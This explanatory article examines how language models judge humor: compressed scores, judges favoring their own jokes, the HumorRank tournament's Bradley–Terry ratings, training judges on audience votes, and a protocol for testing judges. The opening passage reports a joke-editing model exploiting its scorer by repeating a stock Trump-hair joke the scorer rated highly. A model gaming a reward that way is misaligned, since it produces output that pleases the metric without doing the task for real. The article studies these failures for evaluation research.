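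Training on the scorer's ratings alone changed the model's choices only slightly. Adding the reward for surprise and relevance had a larger effect but made the edits more repetitive. The model used "hair" 126 times, up from 82 before this training, and "trump" 94 times, up from 65. Both words belong to a familiar joke about Trump's hair, which the model had learned from human examples and often used where it made no sense. In a headline about German police preventing a terrorist attack, every version of the model replaced "attack" with "toupee", including the one trained only to imitate human jokes. The scorer rated this edit highly, so further training would have done little to discourage it.

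## Which evaluation designs reduce these biases?

Asking a judge to choose between two jokes on the same topic stops it from giving almost every joke the same score, and training a judge on an audience's votes makes it better at predicting what that audience will like. Neither design has been shown to reduce context neglect, mainly because researchers tested both on jokes written for the topics they accompanied. Anyone who uses an LLM to judge humor therefore needs extra controls.

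### What went wrong with absolute ratings?

*HumorRank* is a tournament that ranks language models by the jokes they write, and its appendix describes earlier designs that failed. The researchers first tried absolute ratings, collecting about 11 to 15 jokes for each of 1,000 to 1,200 news headlines and having a judge score every joke on one of three scales.

| Scale | Scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|
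| 0 to 100, with a description of each band | 17,317 | Scores for the same headline spread over 20.6 points on average |
| Four qualities from 1 to 5, combined into a total out of 100 | About 12,000 | 88.5% of the totals were exactly 70.0 |
| 1 to 20 | About 12,000 | 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16 |

Scoring four separate qualities was meant to make the judge draw finer distinctions, but the judge gave most jokes nearly the same pattern of scores, such as 4, 4, 3 and 4. On 30.8% of the headlines, every joke got an identical total. The 1-to-20 scale was little better, with all the scores within one point of each other on 22.2% of the headlines. Neither more criteria nor a different range of numbers fixed this extreme score compression.

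The evidence against the 0-to-100 scale is weaker. It comes partly from one headline about body wipes, for which fifteen jokes received only six different scores. Two rambling jokes of 161 and 163 words got the top score of 87, while two that the researchers considered tighter got 62. But those two jokes are 90 and 113 words long, and a third joke that scored 87 has only 44. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of which jokes deserved higher scores.

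None of the three experiments compared the scores with human ratings. Bunched scores are useless for ranking, but they aren't necessarily wrong, since people might also find many of these jokes about equally funny. A pairwise comparison produces a winner more often, but that winner may not be the joke people find funnier.

### Why not use the strongest models as judges?

The researchers next tried pairwise comparisons. Nine models each wrote a joke for the same headline, which gives 36 pairs per headline. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the pairs for five headlines, and each chose its own joke in 35 of the 40 pairs that included it (87.5%). Two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3 32B, judged ten headlines.

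*HumorRank* rejected all four candidate judges, citing self-preference. Some of the wins they gave their own jokes could reflect better jokes, but the full tournament later used two other judges, whose verdicts on 300 headlines allow a comparison.

| Model | Wins when judging itself | Wins with Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Wins with Qwen 2.5 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
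| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | About 75% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 57.5% | 45.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-5's result was almost the same under its own judging as under the other judges, so the pilot provides hardly any evidence that it favored itself. Gemini's result under its own judging was 87.5%, far above its other two results, and GPT-OSS also did much better when it judged itself. Five or ten headlines is a small sample, but those two gaps are probably real. The tournament may have lost a good judge by rejecting GPT-5.

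Llama, which became the main judge, ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine. They won 21.8% of their duels when Llama judged and 19.8% when Qwen judged, so any self-preference was small.

An early version of the instructions for comparing two jokes encouraged long reasoning, and the judge declared a tie about 62% of the time. The researchers then told it to trust its first impression and to call a tie only when the jokes were really equal. Fewer ties make a ranking easier to calculate but not necessarily more accurate, because a tie is the correct answer when an audience would split evenly over two jokes.

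### How does the final tournament work?

In the final version, the judge reads a headline and two jokes about it. It returns a brief reason, a winner or a tie, and tags from three fixed lists. The tags describe how the winning joke works (such as through wordplay), how it delivers the punchline (such as concisely or deadpan), and what is wrong with the losing joke. Llama judged every pair, and then Qwen 2.5 72B judged the same pairs.

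The jokes came from two sets of prompts. One was the 300 headlines from MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate), a joke-writing contest. The other had 400 prompts of eight kinds, including everyday situations and quotations. Together, the two sets produced 25,200 pairs of jokes for each judge.

The tags make verdicts easier to inspect, but whether they also make verdicts more accurate is unknown because the researchers changed several parts of the design at once. Some tags barely distinguish one joke from another. In *HumorGen*, a related project by the same team, Llama tagged 96.1% of winning jokes as having a well-placed punchline and 85.2% as using incongruity.

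The list of flaws also has no tag for a good joke that doesn't fit its headline. A losing joke can be tagged as clichéd, confusing, offensive, overexplained, weak or having a buried punchline. "Confusing" comes closest, but a line about funeral directors isn't confusing merely because it appears under a headline about taxis.

To limit position bias, the researchers swapped the order of the jokes across comparisons. This prevents a judge that favors whichever joke comes first from helping one model more than another, but it doesn't correct the individual mistakes, which pull every model's win rate toward 50%. Each judge apparently saw each pair only once, since the number of verdicts equals the number of pairs. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal these mistakes but require twice as many verdicts.

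### Turning wins into ratings

The tournament converts wins into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each contestant i has a rating Rᵢ, and its chance of beating contestant j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A computer searches for the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change that likelihood, so the researchers fix the average at 1000.

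With Llama as judge, GPT-5 has a rating of 1307.5 on the headlines and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1115.1. The exponent is (1115.1 − 1307.5)/400 = −0.481, and 10^−0.481 is about 0.33. Therefore

P(GPT-5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro) = 1 / (1 + 0.33) ≈ 0.75.

Llama should prefer GPT-5's joke about three times out of four, but this prediction applies to an audience only to the extent that Llama's preferences match the audience's.

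In a full tournament, where every contestant meets every other equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings put the contestants in the same order as their win rates. The ratings are more useful when researchers can't compare every pair. *HumorRank* also tested a smaller schedule that used only 12 of the 36 pairs per headline and mostly matched models of similar strength. On that schedule, the team's own joke-writing model, HumorGen-7B, won 64.1% of its comparisons and GPT-OSS 120B won 49.3%. GPT-OSS still got the higher rating, 1077 against 1042, because Bradley–Terry gives more credit for results against stronger opponents.

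### What do the tournament's checks show?

The two judges produced nearly the same ranking. Kendall's τ between them was 0.889 on both sets of prompts, so they ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models the same way. They gave the same verdict on 82.9% of the individual duels. The reduced schedule kept τ at 0.889 on the headlines, but cutting the number of pairs to 8 per headline lowered it to 0.667.

A high correlation was easier to reach because the models being compared varied so much in win rate. With Llama as the judge, GPT-5 had an 84.0% win rate on the headlines and the smallest Qwen model had 6.5%. Two mediocre judges could agree about models that far apart. The reversals all involved models in the middle of the table, where it is hardest to choose between them.

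Two judges can also share a bias. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the eight types of Oogiri reply in the same order, so comparing them would not have revealed that both overrated AI jokes. The tournament's two judges are separate models, but they used the same instructions and tags, which could lead them to make similar mistakes.

The researchers compared the model judges with three master's students, who had studied humor or language technology, on 90 pairs of jokes. The students' agreement with Llama did not differ significantly from their agreement with one another.

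This is a low bar, because the students agreed so little. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.416, and even that is inflated because the labels were model names. If the nine models won about equally often, the students' actual rate of agreement would be

1 − (1 − 0.416) × 8/9 ≈ 0.48.

Any two students would then have agreed on about half of the pairs. By the same calculation, the two LLM judges would have agreed on about 56%, far below their 82.9% in the full tournament. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the judges' verdicts were much less stable on close pairs.

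All 90 pairs contained two reasonably funny jokes about the same headline. Neither this check nor the tournament included a joke written for a different headline, so a judge could pass both while ignoring the headline. It would be simple to add a tenth contestant that submits GPT-5's jokes under the wrong headlines. Its rating, on the same scale as the other contestants' ratings, would show how much a joke's fit with its headline affects the judge's decisions.

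### Does it help to score one criterion at a time?

A pairwise choice doesn't show whether a joke lost because it was unclear, irrelevant or stale. Researchers who need to know that still have to ask the judge to rate each quality separately, and its rating of one quality can influence the others (a halo effect). One remedy is to ask for each rating in a new request, so that the judge never sees its other scores.

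Tutone and colleagues used this design for short stories in August 2026. They first had Llama 3.3 70B return all 11 scores at once, but the scores for different qualities moved together too closely. They then gave the model one story and one definition at a time, and ran the process three times. For 200 stories, this takes 6,600 requests, compared with 600 when the model returns all 11 scores at once.

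They made the switch after preliminary tests, so the main study can't show how much it helped. The test on student essays described earlier is better evidence, and there separate scoring roughly halved the halo effect. But separate scoring didn't stop the judge from giving AI-written stories perfect scores. For the human stories, its rank correlation with readers was highest for the amount of detail, at 0.31, and was 0.23 for overall creativity. These correlations are low partly because the human scores were noisy, with only about two ratings per story.

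Separate scoring is harder to apply to jokes because some of their qualities should rise and fall together. The Oogiri judges already lowered funniness scores too little when relevance fell, and they might lower them even less if the request for a funniness score never mentions relevance. A sensible compromise is to include the topic in every request and define funniness as how well the reply works as an answer to it. No published study appears to have tested separate scoring on jokes, with or without this change.

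### Training a judge on an audience's votes

Better instructions may not help a model that lacks information about what the audience likes. Zhou and colleagues tried to supply that information by writing eleven audience personas for four models to adopt, including a *New Yorker* reader, a lawyer, a computer science student and the magazine's former cartoon editor, Bob Mankoff. The models then picked which of two captions they expected the crowd to prefer.

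The personas had little consistent effect. GPT-4o was right 73.5% of the time without one and between 70.2% and 76.5% with one. Most of these results come from 200 pairs, so differences of a few points could be chance. The Mankoff persona left GPT-4o's accuracy at 73.5% but lowered o3-mini's from 70% to 62%. Very different personas also tended to pick the same captions. The computer science student agreed with the others 88% of the time.

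The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, with the crowd's favorite in each pair as the correct answer. For each pair, the model received a description of the cartoon and, in the best version, an explanation of each caption written by o1-preview, another OpenAI model. They tested it on 100 other cartoons.

| Judge | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30th–39th against 300th–309th |
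|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o trained on votes | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o trained on votes, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Majority vote of five human experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |

Training on votes raised accuracy by much more than any persona did. The models without extra training also received explanations, along with five examples and a persona, so the explanations can't account for the whole gain. Correcting mistakes in the cartoon descriptions also raised the best version's accuracy, from 81.3% to 84.7%. These figures come from the published paper. In an earlier preprint, Zhou and colleagues reported 82.4% and 63.2%.

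The comparison with experts is imprecise because they judged only 50 pairs of each kind, which gives a standard error of about five points on their 84.0%. Their pairs may also have been slightly easier, because they always compared the top-ranked caption with the one in 1,000th place, while the model's pairs could include any of the top ten. On the other hand, unlike the experts, the model was trained on thousands of this crowd's votes. It learned one audience's taste, which may not transfer to Oogiri voters or even to readers of another magazine.

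A contest with human judges offers some practical support for learning from votes. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry to the contest, MWAHAHA. The system generated many different jokes, then selected among them with a model of human preferences. It came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Its English rating was 1041, which implies that it would beat an opponent rated 1000 about 56% of the time. The result shows that the whole system worked, but not how much the selection contributed.

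Training a judge on votes doesn't necessarily teach it to check whether a caption fits its cartoon. Every caption in the study by Zhou and colleagues was a contest entry for the cartoon it appeared with, so the training data had no examples of a brilliant caption losing because it was paired with the wrong cartoon.

Adding mismatched captions to the training data might help, but this would need careful testing because Lange's humor scorer got worse at ranking real captions after it was trained on artificial bad ones.

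### How much of an audience's taste can a rubric describe?

Collecting thousands of votes is expensive. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026) measures how well written criteria can replace those votes. It covers 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from mathematics to humor, using choices people had already made, such as which jokes to upvote on Reddit.

For each task, the researchers built three predictors. The first used only features that a program can compute, such as the length of a text. The second added a language model's scores of the text against criteria stated in words. The third also learned directly from the texts and people's choices, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had described. The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a text people preferred above one they did not. Random guessing gives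 an AUC of 0.5.

The share of predictable taste that words can capture is then

(AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%. For upvotes on Reddit jokes, it was about 85%, which surprised the researchers because they had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The most useful criteria for jokes included misdirection and whether people would want to share the joke. Across the humor tasks, programs captured only about 34% of what the written criteria did, the lowest share of any field.

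The 85% is a share of what the full model could predict, which excludes personal taste and chance, so it doesn't mean that a rubric explains 85% of what makes people laugh. Individual criteria were also weak predictors. Misdirection alone had an AUC of 0.607, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The criteria may have succeeded where the personas failed because they were developed very differently. The researchers searched thousands of jokes with known votes for features that predicted success, refined the wording of each criterion and trained a model to combine the scores. A persona gives a judge only a vague description of an audience, from which it has to infer the audience's taste. Written criteria may therefore be good enough for jokes if someone derives them from the audience's own votes.

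The study is little help with context neglect, because jokes on Reddit usually include their own setup, leaving no separate topic for the judge to ignore. For Oogiri or cartoon captions, a rubric would also need a criterion for how well the joke fits the prompt or cartoon, and the judge would have to apply it properly.

### A practical protocol for testing a judge

The following six checks target the biases found in the Oogiri data. Researchers have tried most of them on humor in some form, but no published study appears to have combined all six.

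1. **Swap the topics.** Have the judge score about 200 good replies twice, once with their own topic and once with another topic of the same kind. People should rate a sample of both versions, so that there is a human drop in funniness to compare with the judge's. The three Oogiri judges' drops were only 4% to 32% of the human one. If the scores are about as spread out as theirs, 200 replies will give a margin of error of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to reveal a failure of that size. Sakabe and colleagues tested swapped topics on humor, although they did not score the same replies both ways.

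2. **Remove the topic.** Ask for the scores again with only the reply. To find out how much the scores vary by chance, also score the replies twice with the topic present. If removing it changes the scores no more than repeating the request does, the judge is rating the reply alone. Humor research has only partial tests of this. Hessel and colleagues had a model choose between captions without a description of the cartoon, while Fettach and colleagues predicted models' choices without the setup, although the models themselves had seen it. *MM-JudgeBias* removed questions and images from judges' instructions, but not for jokes.

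3. **Include human-written anchors.** Mix in human replies that received many, some and few votes. They show what the judge's scores mean and whether it puts ordinary AI jokes above the best human ones. The High, Mid and Low replies did this for Oogiri. The tournament in *HumorRank* had no human contestants, so it can't show how any model compares with a person. Researchers could also give the judge a few anchors as examples of low, middling and high scores, but this use appears to be untested for absolute ratings of humor.

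4. **Check the spread of every criterion.** Publish the standard deviation and the share of replies that received the most common score. This check has already worked on humor, where it exposed the four-part scale that kept returning 70.0 and the Oogiri judges' nearly constant clarity scores. A criterion that gives almost every reply a 4 should not count toward a ranking. A wide spread doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, though, since random numbers are also spread out.

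5. **Report text and image topics separately.** An overall average would have hidden how much less Claude Sonnet 4 penalized mismatched jokes when the topic was an image. The Oogiri study made this comparison on humor, but with different jokes for each kind of topic. The stronger version, with the same captions for a cartoon and its written description, remains untested for funniness ratings.

6. **Compare the judge with a human sample.** The sample should contain the kinds of comparison the judge will actually make, including close pairs and AI jokes against human ones. The raters should come from the intended audience, because paid crowd workers are a poor substitute for it. Several people should rate each pair, which also shows how much agreement is possible. This is the most widely tested step in humor research, but the samples are often too small. With 90 pairs, the margin of error on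 an agreement rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, and it takes roughly 400 pairs to halve it.
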